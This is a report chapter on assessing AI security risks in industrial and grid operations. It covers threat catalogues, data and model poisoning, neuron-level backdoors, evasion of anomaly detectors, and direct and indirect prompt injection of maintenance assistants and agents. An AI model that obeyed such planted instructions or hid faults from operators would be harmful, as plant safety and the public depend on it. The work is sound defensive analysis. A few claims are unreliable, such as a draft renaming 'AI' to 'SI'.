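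### AI that nobody recorded

Some AI components are missing from the inventory because nobody bought them as AI. The asset register may list a device only as a controller even if it has a built-in model, such as CISA's example of one that predicts changes in grid frequency. A routine software update could also add a model to equipment that had none when the operator assessed it.

Purchasing records will not show these features, so the assessor has to ask suppliers about each product. Good questions are whether any function depends on a trained model, whether the model sends data elsewhere, and what stops working if the operator disables it. "Does it contain AI?" is a poor question because suppliers use the term loosely.

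Staff also bring in AI systems without approval or records, a practice called *shadow AI*. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes security risks in infrastructure, gives examples such as using public chatbots to troubleshoot, write code and analyse incidents. Its main concern is operational data reaching outside servers.

The harm from a leak depends on what an employee pastes into the chatbot. A temperature reading soon loses most of its value to an attacker, but CISA warns that network diagrams and safety documents stay useful for a long time. The chatbot's output can also enter the plant, which may matter more for safety than the leak. If a technician asks a chatbot to repair a controller program and installs the result, unreviewed code then controls the pumps.

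Logs of traffic to AI services will show some of this use on company computers but none of it on a technician's own phone. The assessor therefore has to ask staff what they use and why. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the company offers an approved tool for the same job and does not punish them for the answer.

### Rating the consequences

Consequence ratings should start from the function the component serves. The model's accuracy is a poor guide, because a model that is right 99% of the time can still miss a critical failure. Identical models can also need very different ratings depending on where they are used. Missing a failure in a factory's spare generator may only lead to a repair, while the same error could black out an island that has just two generators.

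Suppose the generator in the example is on such an island. Either machine can carry the summer load alone, but meeting winter demand takes both. The assessors go through the ways the component can fail and rate each for loss of service, physical harm and recovery time. All the figures are invented.

| What goes wrong | Loss of service | Physical harm | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | None if staff do the work in summer | Very unlikely | 4 days of planned work |
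| Missed failure | In winter, 8,000 homes lose power in turns | Flying parts could injure staff, and homes go without heating | 5 months for a new rotor |
| No predictions | None at first | None at first | Same day, if staff can still inspect by hand |
| Theft of sensor data | None directly | None directly | Nobody can recover the secrecy |

An attacker who wants to cause a blackout can wait for the coldest week, whereas a random breakdown is equally likely at any time of year. Assessors should therefore rate the consequences of an attack as if it happened at the worst realistic moment.

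Assessors should count an existing safeguard only if it would still work during the attack. A device that stops the generator when vibration gets too high might cut the repair from five months to two weeks, but it will not help if it reads the sensor that the attacker has falsified.

Recovery time includes restoring the model as well as the machine. If training data is poisoned, the operator needs to find out when the poisoning began, retrain the model on earlier data and test the result. If backups go back 90 days and the poisoning started a year ago, there may be no clean data. Meanwhile, staff have to work without the model, and CISA warns that they may have lost the skills to do so. A timed exercise with the model switched off will give a better estimate than a discussion.

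CISA lists typical impacts of AI failures on OT, such as lost availability and safety risks, but provides no scale for grading them, so each operator has to set its own. For example, an operator might rate a loss "high" if more than 1,000 homes lose power for over six hours. It should set these thresholds before rating anything, because people who want a particular result can easily adjust them to get it. It should also keep the three ratings separate, because an average could make a possible death look less serious if the outage is short. Some methods rank risks by consequence and ignore likelihood.

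### When several operators share a model or supplier

An operator that rates the consequences only for its own plant will underestimate the harm if neighbouring operators depend on the same model. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a transmission grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant searches manuals, incident tickets, the supplier's advisories and notes on the grid's layout.

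An attacker tampers with one of these sources, or with a model update, before it reaches the company. During a stressful incident, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired employee accepts it. The action puts more strain on neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the same false information, which slows recovery.

Most of the harm in this scenario occurs outside the AI component, and some of it outside the company. An assessor who considered only the assistant's wrong answer would rate the consequences far too low. The assessor also has to identify who or what acts on the answer, and then who depends on those people or systems.

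In the scenario, the trouble spreads from one company to its neighbours. A shared supplier creates a different danger, because a single compromised model or update can reach many operators at once. Suppose two neighbouring utilities each face a 2% chance a year that someone compromises their assistant. If these events are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. If half of each utility's 2% instead comes from an attack on their common supplier that would hit both, that chance rises to about 1%, 25 times as high, although neither utility's own risk has changed.

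This matters most where operators rely on each other in an emergency. A utility that expects to import power from its neighbour should check whether the same attack could disable the neighbour too. If it could, the utility should rate the consequences as if it could not import that power.

The evidence for such chains of failure is thin, and the grid scenario is an illustration, not a recorded incident. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 covered new abilities for attackers and defenders, and only 23 covered failures that spread between systems. They call this evidence sparse and say the spread is hard to observe. Sharing also has advantages, since a large supplier may have better security staff than a small utility and can repair every customer's model at once. The connections between systems are the reason to include shared failures, and they support a higher consequence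 rating much better than they support any particular probability.

An operator can ask its supplier how many nearby operators use the same model and whether they all receive updates on the same day. If the supplier releases updates in stages, the first few customers may discover a bad one before the rest install it. But few operators will learn what their neighbours run, so a regulator or grid coordinator could collect AI bills of materials from all of them and look for matching hashes.

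## Choosing a threat catalogue and applying it

After listing the assets, the assessors must work out how someone could attack each one. A threat catalogue means they don't have to think of every attack themselves. But the published catalogues serve different purposes, and none covers both learned models and industrial equipment well, so an operator usually needs at least two.

### The attack classes

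The catalogues use many names, but most of their entries on AI belong to seven classes.

In *data poisoning*, the attacker alters the examples a model learns from. Suppose a waterworks retrains its pump model every quarter on technicians' repair records. A dishonest contractor logs several failed bearings as routine replacements, and the next version of the model learns that the vibration before those failures is harmless. He could try to make the model less accurate overall, which staff would probably notice, or make it miss one fault on one type of pump, which they might not. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct (here, the record of which pumps failed) and alters only the readings, so checking the labels against the workshop's invoices would not reveal the attack.

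*Model poisoning* changes a model's weights, often before the operator receives them. The attacker may want to plant a *backdoor*, which is a hidden response to a rare signal called the *trigger*. For example, a grid company might download a free image model to inspect its power lines from drone photographs. The model works well, except that it passes any insulator with a certain coloured tag next to it. Tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal this. Poisoned training data can also create a backdoor, but editing the weights directly may require very little change. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small calculating units of a model, could plant a backdoor in a capable AI agent. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect the unusual edits. This helps an operator that holds the weights,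 but one that rents a model in the cloud has to rely on the provider to check for them.

An *evasion* attack alters a model's input without changing the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites altered stop signs that image models misclassified as speed limit signs. In a plant, the input is more often a stream of numbers, and an attacker might adjust a few pressure readings so that a leak detector classifies a leaking pipe as normal. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which small changes will move the output most, while a *black-box* attacker lacks the weights and has to find those changes by querying the model or testing on a substitute.

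Confidentiality attacks get information out of a model. *Model extraction* copies the model through queries, *membership inference* reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and *reconstruction* recovers some of that data. If an electricity company trains a demand forecast on its large customers' meter readings, an attacker might learn from the model when a factory shuts down for maintenance. A language model can also leak its system prompt or the documents it has looked up.

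*Prompt injection* can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, someone who uses the language model types the hostile instructions. A contractor with a login to a railway's maintenance assistant might tell it to ignore its rules and print the signalling diagrams. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read. A supplier's manual, for example, might contain an order in invisible white text to leave the brake test out of every checklist. The attacker needs no account, and the employee who asks for the checklist has done nothing wrong. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* recounts a case from 2025 in which a single crafted email extracted corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without anyone clicking anything.

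AI agents can call *tools*, such as a database search, an email account or a program that issues work orders. *Tool misuse* means getting an agent to use a tool for the attacker's purposes. The agent already has permission, so the attacker does not need to break into the tool. For example, a gas company might let its agent open firewall ports for maintenance crews, and a forged request could cause the agent to open one for an intruder. Cycode describes another 2025 incident, in which instructions to wipe data reached nearly a million developers through Amazon's AI coding extension.

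*Denial of service* makes a model unavailable, too slow or too expensive to run. The attacker can flood it with requests or send inputs that take unusually long to process. Vassilev and colleagues list the latter as *energy-latency* attacks. During a storm, thousands of fake alarms could delay the model that ranks the real ones for a grid control room, and a ten-minute delay may make the ranking useless.

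One attack can combine several classes, as when injected text leads an agent to misuse a tool. Class names also vary between catalogues. Tampering with retrieved documents is called data poisoning in prEN 18282 but may be called indirect prompt injection elsewhere. Assessors should describe what the attacker does and use class names mainly to look up threats in a catalogue.

### Taxonomies, technique lists, rankings and requirements

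A *taxonomy* sorts attacks into classes so that people mean the same thing by the same word. It helps assessors notice a class they have forgotten, but an attack's inclusion is not evidence that anyone has carried it out. The most useful taxonomy for AI is probably NIST's AI 100-2, whose latest final edition is by Vassilev and colleagues. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goal, knowledge, and capabilities and access.

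The two-page index of AI 100-2 makes a good first checklist. It has 36 entries but only 23 different codes, because some attacks serve several goals. Prompt injection, for example, appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. An assessor should consider the effect of such an attack under each goal separately, since an injected instruction that stops an assistant from working does different damage from one that makes it leak network diagrams.

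On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition, SP 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on AI agents and adds an index of attacks on them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", so a search for the old term may miss the draft. Operators that use agents can already consult the index for ideas, but should record that it is a draft because the wording may change.

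ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a threat taxonomy for AI in 2020 and a report on securing machine learning in 2021. The 2020 taxonomy covers accidents, outages and natural disasters as well as attacks, which suits operators who want to assess attacks and failures together. Both reports predate the widespread use of language models and contain little on prompt injection or agents. ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on threats and failures specific to AI and how to detect and reduce them. A draft circulated in 2025, so an operator should check which version is current before citing it in a contract.

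A *technique list* describes how attackers proceed, step by step. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two of them. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and the older ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computers, phones and industrial control systems. Both arrange techniques under *tactics*, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in, stealing passwords or causing damage. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS is more mixed, because it also includes techniques that have worked only in research. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each ATLAS technique now has one of three levels of evidence:

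- *feasible*: it has worked in a research setting
- *demonstrated*: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system
- *realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

An assessment should state which release of ATLAS it used, because the catalogue grows quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, released that November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Much of the new material concerns agents and language models.

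A *ranked list* is a guide to what deserves attention first. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes one for applications that use language models and another for AI agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the August 2026 ranking for language models: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the stored data that models search, and improper handling of outputs. *Excessive agency* means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. *Unbounded consumption* covers denial of service and runaway costs.

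The list for agents, which OWASP developed with more than 100 experts, came out in December 2025. It includes hijacked goals, tool misuse and failures that spread from one agent to another. Both lists reflect the concerns of software companies in general, so an item in tenth place could easily be the worst problem at a particular plant. Improper output handling, for instance, matters a great deal if the output goes straight to a controller.

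A *set of requirements* states what an organisation must do. ETSI's EN 304 223, from December 2025, contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. A companion report, TR 104 128, explains how to meet them. One principle requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems, but most of the detail about each attack has to come from other sources. The standard is more useful for checking contracts and protective measures than for finding threats, and an operator that meets every requirement could still have overlooked a way into its own plant.

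| Catalogue | Kind | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Taxonomy | Attacks on predictive and generative models, sorted by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge | Who attacks, and what then happens to the plant |
| ENISA's 2020 and 2021 reports | Taxonomies | Attacks on machine learning, and accidents | Prompt injection and agents |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Threats specific to AI and ways to reduce them | Ordinary attacks on IT and OT |
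| MITRE ATLAS | Technique list | The stages of an attack on an AI system, with case studies and levels of evidence | Controllers, safety devices and physical damage |
| MITRE ATT&CK for industrial control systems | Technique list | The stages of an attack on plant equipment, up to physical damage | Poisoning and evasion of learned models |
| OWASP list for language models | Ranked list | Common weaknesses in applications that use language models | Predictive models and sensor data |
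| OWASP list for agents | Ranked list | Hijacked agents, misused tools and spreading failures | The physical process an agent may control |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements | The duties of developers and operators over a system's life | How each attack works |

The choice depends mainly on the type of model. For a predictive model that reads sensors, AI 100-2, ATLAS and ATT&CK for industrial control systems should be enough. The OWASP list for language models adds little for such a model but is important for an assistant that searches manuals. If the assistant can also issue work orders, the operator needs the OWASP list for agents too. A small waterworks without a security team could begin with the two-page NIST index and ATT&CK's list of physical effects, and leave the detailed techniques to a consultant.

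### One attack, from an office computer to a broken generator

The maintenance model for the island generator shows why an operator needs an AI threat catalogue as well as an industrial one. In this invented case, an attacker wants to cause a blackout in winter, when the island needs both generators.

| Step | What happens | Where to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planner opens a fake invoice, and the attacker takes over the planner's office computer. | ATT&CK, part for office IT |
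| 2 | With a stolen password, the attacker reaches the server that sends historian data to the cloud. | ATT&CK, part for office IT |
| 3 | The attacker compares old readings with old predictions to learn what the model treats as healthy. | ATLAS |
| 4 | As a bearing begins to fail, the attacker alters its readings on the way to the cloud. | ATLAS and AI 100-2, under evasion |
| 5 | The model gives no warning, and the scheduling software books no crew. | The operator's own inventory |
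| 6 | The attacker enters the control network and disables the device that stops the generator when it vibrates too much. | ATT&CK for industrial control systems |
| 7 | The bearing breaks in January, and parts of the rotor go with it. | ATT&CK for industrial control systems |

An assessor with only ATLAS would follow the attack as far as the missed warning, which would look like a prediction error, and might end the written threat with "reduced model accuracy". An assessor with only the industrial part of ATT&CK would see little wrong until step 6, because until then the attacker has changed nothing in the control network. Neither would see that the damage comes from the missed warning together with the disabled device, which would have kept the repair much shorter if it had been working.

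Two tactics in ATT&CK for industrial control systems are especially useful here. *Inhibit Response Function* covers techniques that stop alarms, safety devices and staff from reacting to a problem, and *Impair Process Control* covers techniques that manipulate the process itself. A model that predicts failures is in effect part of the plant's response function, so an attacker who stops it from predicting them inhibits that function without touching a safety device.

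Step 4 also depends on a fault occurring, because the attacker can use the model to hide a fault but not to create one. The attacker must either wait for a bearing to wear out, which might take years, or damage it through the control system, which requires carrying out step 6 much earlier. An assessor who writes out the whole path will notice this and account for it when estimating the likelihood.

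MITRE has begun to bring its two lists closer together. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, adds AI-focused techniques to the part for office IT (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). These include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). The new techniques in the industrial part concern how attackers run their code and communicate with the equipment they have taken over, so operators still have to connect attacks on models with physical effects themselves.

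Assessors can match attacks on the model to effects on the plant in both directions. For each attack, they ask what the wrong output would change in the plant and look up that effect in the industrial list. They then go through the industrial effects and ask whether the model could cause or conceal each one. The second pass is quick because the list of effects is short, and it can find threats that the first misses. For example, an assessor who starts from "the operators lose sight of the process" may realise that staff now watch only the model's summary screen.

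### From catalogue entries to written threats

Checking every technique in a catalogue against every type of asset is slow. ATLAS's 84 techniques and the eight types of asset in the previous section make 672 pairs, and the 78 techniques for industrial control systems in version 20 of ATT&CK add another 624. At five minutes each, the 1,296 pairs would take 108 hours, and most of the pairs would be irrelevant. Three filters shorten the work.

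Assessors first filter the catalogue by asset. If the component has no system prompt and retrieves no documents, they can remove the techniques that target those assets. For the generator's model, this removes most of the material on language models. But the assessors should check before they delete it, because the supplier may use a language model to turn technicians' handwritten repair notes into training data, and a note could then carry a prompt injection.

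For each remaining technique, the assessors next ask who has the access it needs and who could get it. Intruders use other people's passwords, so a list of people with access to the training data should include anyone who could take over a data engineer's account. It should also include suppliers and contractors.

The last filter is the model's role, which determines which effects are possible. If a model only informs or recommends, a wrong output can usually cause harm only if a person also fails to notice it. If the model acts, no second failure is necessary. The generator's model acts in practice, so assessors who relied on its manual would wrongly discard the threat that an attacker could use false warnings to take a generator out of service in January.

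The assessor still has to turn the remaining catalogue entries into a list of threats specific enough to rate. "Data poisoning" is too vague, because nobody can estimate its likelihood without knowing who would do it and how. Each threat should name an actor, the access they have or could get, the act, and the effect on the service. Protection profiles state threats in a similar way. For the generator, the list might begin as follows.

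| Actor | Access | Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who calibrates the sensors | Calibration laptop | Shifts the vibration readings downwards | The model misses a worn bearing, and the generator breaks in winter |
| Intruder in the office network | Password for the data transfer server | Alters readings on the way to the cloud | The same |
| Technician with a grievance | Repair records | Records bearing failures as routine work for a year | After retraining, the model misses that type of failure |
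| Criminal group that has broken into the supplier | Update channel | Replaces the weights with a version that gives false warnings | Several customers take generators out of service in the same week |
| Criminal group that demands a ransom | The supplier's public internet address | Floods the service with requests | No predictions for several days, so staff inspect by hand |

The first two threats have the same effect but need separate rows, because encrypting the data on its way to the cloud might stop the intruder but not the contractor.

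Splitting a threat into too many rows can also make it rank too low. Suppose the intruder's attack has a likelihood of 4% a year and would cost €2 million, an expected loss of €80,000 a year. If the assessors split it into eight variants, one for each way of altering the readings, and give each a likelihood of 0.5%, each row has an expected loss of €10,000. All eight would rank below a €20,000 theft of maintenance records, although the plant's overall risk is the same. Variants should usually stay in one row if they share an actor, an access route and an effect, and the same measure would stop them.

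The assessors should also keep the threats they have discarded, each with the reason and the change that would bring it back.

| Excluded threat | Reason | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No language model reads or writes anything in the component, as the supplier has confirmed in writing | The supplier adds a chat function or automated reading of repair notes |
| Membership inference | The training data contain only the operator's own machine readings, and it is no secret that the operator has these machines | The supplier trains one model on several customers' data |
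| Misuse of an agent's tools | The model produces a number and cannot call any tool | Someone connects it to software that orders spare parts |

A valid reason for excluding a threat is a fact about the component that makes the attack impossible or harmless, and that another person can check. "Unlikely" and "no known incidents" do not belong in the column of reasons. Likelihood is a later step, and an assessor who removes rare attacks at this stage has rated them without writing down a rating. Hardly any attacks on AI in infrastructure are on record, so accepting "no known incidents" would exclude almost every threat.

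### Researchers' attacks and attackers' attacks

Some security specialists object that AI threat catalogues describe what researchers have published, and that real attackers may do something else. NIST's taxonomy is good evidence for this objection, because it comes from a literature review, conversations with experts and its authors' own research. Researchers have reason to prefer new and clever attacks, whereas someone who wants to stop a pump may find it easier to steal a password.

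OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language models allows a rare comparison of expert opinion with recorded incidents. Project co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases of software vulnerabilities and AI harms, and that 6,639 of them contained enough detail to classify. Practitioners again voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten on the number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

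OWASP kept prompt injection in first place. It argues that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, but the database cannot confirm it because blocked attacks leave no entry. The count could also be low because victims fail to recognise an injection or record only its result, such as a data leak. Or the experts may be wrong about how often attackers use it.

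The experts did better on disclosure of sensitive information, in second place, where their view closely matched the incidents. The same seems true of excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. So the objection applies strongly to some entries but hardly at all to others.

ATLAS's levels of evidence address this more directly, because users can now separate what attackers have done from what researchers have shown to be possible. Plant operators should still read the label "realized" with care, since it means that someone used the technique against some AI system, which may have been an office chatbot. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with the latest phase of work on ATLAS. Five are banks, and the others include security companies, a hospital group, a telephone company and the equipment maker Siemens. None runs a power grid or a waterworks, so attacks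 on chatbots and office agents are likely to reach the catalogue sooner than attacks on a turbine's maintenance model.

ATT&CK for industrial control systems has the opposite strength and weakness. Its techniques come from observation, but it covers only 14 attacker groups and 10 campaigns, compared with 178 groups and 57 campaigns in the part for office IT. One of the new campaigns is a series of attacks on US water utilities, more than 30 of them according to 三村. These cases are good evidence of who attacks waterworks and how they get in, but they give much less information about what such groups would do with a learned model if they found one.

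Operators should use ATT&CK to identify the opening steps of an attack, where the evidence is best, and the AI catalogues to identify what could follow. They should not exclude techniques just because they are labelled "feasible", since a technique shown only in the laboratory can be used in a real attack before the next assessment. They also should not infer how likely an attack is from a high rank or a "realized" label.

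### Why a long list can still be incomplete

A team that has checked 162 techniques may still have missed some threats. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy and terminology are "not intended to be exhaustive". ATLAS gained 18 techniques between September 2025 and version 5.1.0, so a team that had covered the whole list in September would have covered less than four-fifths of it a few months later. The added attacks were probably possible before ATLAS listed them.

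In June 2026, NIST announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can protect a language model from every hostile prompt. The proof extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of axioms can settle every question in mathematics. Adding a rule to block a newly found prompt still leaves another that works. The proof gives no method for finding these prompts, so defenders can still make the search require more resources than most attackers have.

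This result rules out a complete list of dangerous prompts, but catalogues of attack classes can still be useful. The class "indirect prompt injection" includes prompts that nobody has discovered yet. An assessor can write a threat such as "a supplier's manual makes the assistant leave out a safety check" without knowing the exact words an attacker would use. A countermeasure can also work against unknown prompts. If the assistant cannot change a checklist without an engineer's approval, the wording of the attack matters less.

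Defenders of catalogues can also point out that without one, teams usually list the attacks they remember, which tend to be ones they read about recently. A catalogue brings up attacks that nobody on the team has heard of, and a second team can repeat the work and see where its results differ. The objection is a good one when teams treat the catalogue as a test to pass, but it is much weaker when they use it as a reminder.

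The report should give the version and date of each catalogue and the number of threats that came from elsewhere. If that number is zero, the team has probably only copied the catalogues. To find other threats, the assessors can give the table of consequences to a control-room operator and a maintenance engineer, without showing them any catalogue, and ask how they would cause the worst consequence in it. People who know the plant may suggest something that is in no published list, such as swapping the labels on two sensor cables during a night shift so that the model monitors the wrong machine.

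## What experiments show about attacks on industrial models

Attacks on learned models work well in industrial testbeds and simulators. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers hid faults from a water plant's detector, caused power restoration plans to fail, and got language models to issue wrong maintenance orders. Nearly all of these experiments assume the attacker already has the necessary access, so they measure only what happens after a break-in.

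### Hiding a fault from a water plant's detector

An *anomaly detector* learns how a plant's readings normally vary together and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. Researchers often test detectors on data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore that has 51 sensors and actuators and purifies about 19 litres a minute. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known dataset, which covers eleven days in December 2015. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers carried out 36 attacks on it during the other four.

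Detectors are usually measured by their *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. A detector that catches 80 of 100 attacks and raises 20 false alarms scores 0.8. If someone tampers with its inputs so that it catches only 30 attacks, still with 20 false alarms, the score falls to 0.4.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba and Taormina, 2019) showed on a real testbed that an attacker can hide an ongoing attack from such detectors by falsifying sensor readings. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes later attacks that require less tampering. It recounts an experiment on SWaT that hid real attacks by altering fewer than 3 of 12 sensors on average, and adds a new method that changes only the arrival times of readings.

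Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, test a harder attack, in which the operator protects the most important sensor and the attacker can alter only a few others. The detector assesses each sensor partly by its neighbours, and the attacker knows which sensors it links together. In one SWaT example, small changes to a flow meter and a chemical analyser altered the detector's output for a tank's level sensor. Across three datasets, the attack reduced the F1 scores of two advanced detectors by 36% to 50% on average.

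Guarding one sensor therefore protects its reading but not a model's output about that sensor. A conventional high-level alarm that uses only the guarded sensor would still go off.

### Poisoning the data for the next version

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of attack data in a detector's training set. They added recordings of attacks, equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data, to normal SWaT readings and trained 11 types of detector on the mix as if it were all normal. The assumed attacker knew the general design of the system and could alter the training data, but not the finished model or the test data.

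| Detector | F1 with clean data | F1 with 1% attack data added at random |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences (LSTM autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares each reading with similar ones | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Nearest-neighbour detector | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Three of these four had the highest scores on clean data. Simpler statistical models had lower clean scores, but attack data reduced them much less. Principal component analysis, which summarises the readings by their main patterns of variation, scored 0.81 on clean data and never lost more than 0.05, even with 10% attack data. An operator who chose a detector by its clean score would probably have picked one of the more vulnerable ones.

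The full clean training set covers about 77 hours at one reading a second, so 1% is roughly 46 minutes. An engineer who exports last year's readings and forgets to remove an incident could add that much by accident. Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise their poisoning, so a skilled attacker could probably do more with the same amount. They also tried adding random noise to normal readings, which had little effect at the one strength they tested.

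### False grid measurements and altered weather data

A grid control room estimates the state of the network, such as the voltage at each point, from many measurements. A *bad-data test* then checks whether the measurements are consistent with each other. In a simplified linear model, the measurements are z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how the grid is connected and e is measurement noise. If an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, they become H(x + c) + e. These are exactly as consistent as the real measurements, so the test doesn't detect the change, and the estimated state shifts by c.

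Researchers have therefore trained models to recognise the false states. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) built one for a simulated grid with 14 nodes, using 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked states. Its average F1 score across the two classes was 0.97 on ordinary test data. They then let an attacker with full knowledge of the grid and access to the detector's scores search for false states that the detector would accept. The average F1 score fell to 0.33, even though every false state obeyed the simulation's physics.

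In a harder version where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the attacks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the figure to 53% but slightly reduced its ordinary accuracy.

An attacker can manipulate a grid's load forecasts without access to the grid's own measurements. After a blackout, a grid company reconnects customers in stages and uses forecasts of their demand to plan each stage. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated an attack on this process in a 123-node network divided into four microgrids, which are sections with their own generation. The attacker altered the weather data that the forecasting model gets from an outside service. Chao and colleagues designed the attack both for someone who knows the model's weights and for someone who can only query it.

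Changing four to eight weather values made the plans for three of the four microgrids impossible to carry out. In the worst case, 81% of demand went without power, and in the mildest, about 1%. The fourth microgrid recovered normally, probably because it had enough spare generation.

The 81% looks less alarming given how small the forecasting error was. In one run on the worst-hit microgrid, the plan allowed for 2,822 kW and the true load was 2,844 kW, a difference of less than 1%, but the generators could not increase their output fast enough to cover it. Even without an attack, a forecast could easily be wrong by that much, so the experiment mainly shows that the plan had almost no margin. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more generation in reserve, which would help against a bad forecast whatever its cause.

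### Language models in maintenance and control rooms

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied an AI agent that reads an engine's sensors, looks up maintenance procedures and issues work orders. The experiments used NASA's data on turbofan engine wear. The attacker could add a passage to the library of procedures, make small changes to the sensor readings, or both. When the only protection was a defensive prompt, the added passage changed the urgency of the maintenance decision in 29% of cases, and the altered readings succeeded in 54%.

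The researchers then added two checks outside the language model. The first compares each prediction of remaining life with the engine's recent history. An engine's remaining life cannot rise, and it cannot fall by more than one operating cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The second rejects any work order whose urgency differs from what a fixed rule calculates from the same sensor data. The attack success rate fell to 0% for attacks through text and 12% for attacks through sensor readings. The first check sent 2.7% of normal cases to a person.

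The 0% follows from the design, since the second check rejects every order with the wrong urgency. An injected instruction that changes a part of the order other than the urgency still gets through. The checks are still a good example for operators to follow, because they do not depend on the language model detecting an attack.

How easily an attacker can mislead an assistant also depends on its language model. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, inserted instructions into the prompts or source documents for six industrial tasks, including writing maintenance work orders. Over 3,000 trials, the success rate ranged from 11% for a Claude Sonnet model to 90% for a small Qwen model. When the instruction was to replace a true fact with a false one, even the Claude model complied in 45% of trials. The documents were synthetic, and the researchers added no defences.

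*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a team of five agents, all running on the same language model, that operates a simulated nuclear plant. The attacker can send up to ten messages in a session, for example posing as a manager or a supplier, and wins if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. When Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 sessions against four fairly small models, the attacker won between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions against each model. No session succeeded against all four models, but 50 succeeded against at least one.

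More worryingly, a defence that protected one model made another easier to attack in their tests. With ten protective layers switched on, adding an AI safety adviser cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose adviser often approved requests that falsely claimed authority. These figures come from one configuration and could change if the tests were repeated. Still, an operator should not assume that a supplier's test of a defence remains valid after the supplier changes the model.

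### Why an attack that works in the laboratory may fail at a plant

Physical laws link the readings of different sensors. When a pump runs, for example, the flow rises and a tank fills, so an attacker who falsifies one reading may have to falsify several others to match. Erba and Taormina found that playing back old, normal readings caused extra alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the measured values. Hoque and colleagues found that attackers who knew only part of the grid were the easiest to detect, because their false measurements were large and inconsistent.

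That protection is weaker if the attacker has old plant data. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes a model that uses past readings, rather than a plan of the grid, to learn how measurements relate to each other. Its false measurements evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time on average, and conventional bad-data tests almost as often. A copy of the historian database may therefore be as useful to an attacker as a network diagram.

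An attacker with access to several sensors may also not need to attack the model. Mustafa and colleagues explain how a false level reading can keep a pump running until the tank is empty and the pump burns out. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) shows in a simulation that someone who controls both the sensor and the control signals can covertly change the fluoride dose. The attacker doesn't have to fool a learned model to do the damage in either case, but fooling one could keep staff from noticing, which matters if the damage takes weeks to develop.

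A model is most useful to attackers when it takes in data from places where they could not otherwise influence the plant. Someone who can alter a weather feed or a supplier's manual may be able to change a forecast or a work order, even though they cannot open a valve. An assessor with little time should examine those inputs first.

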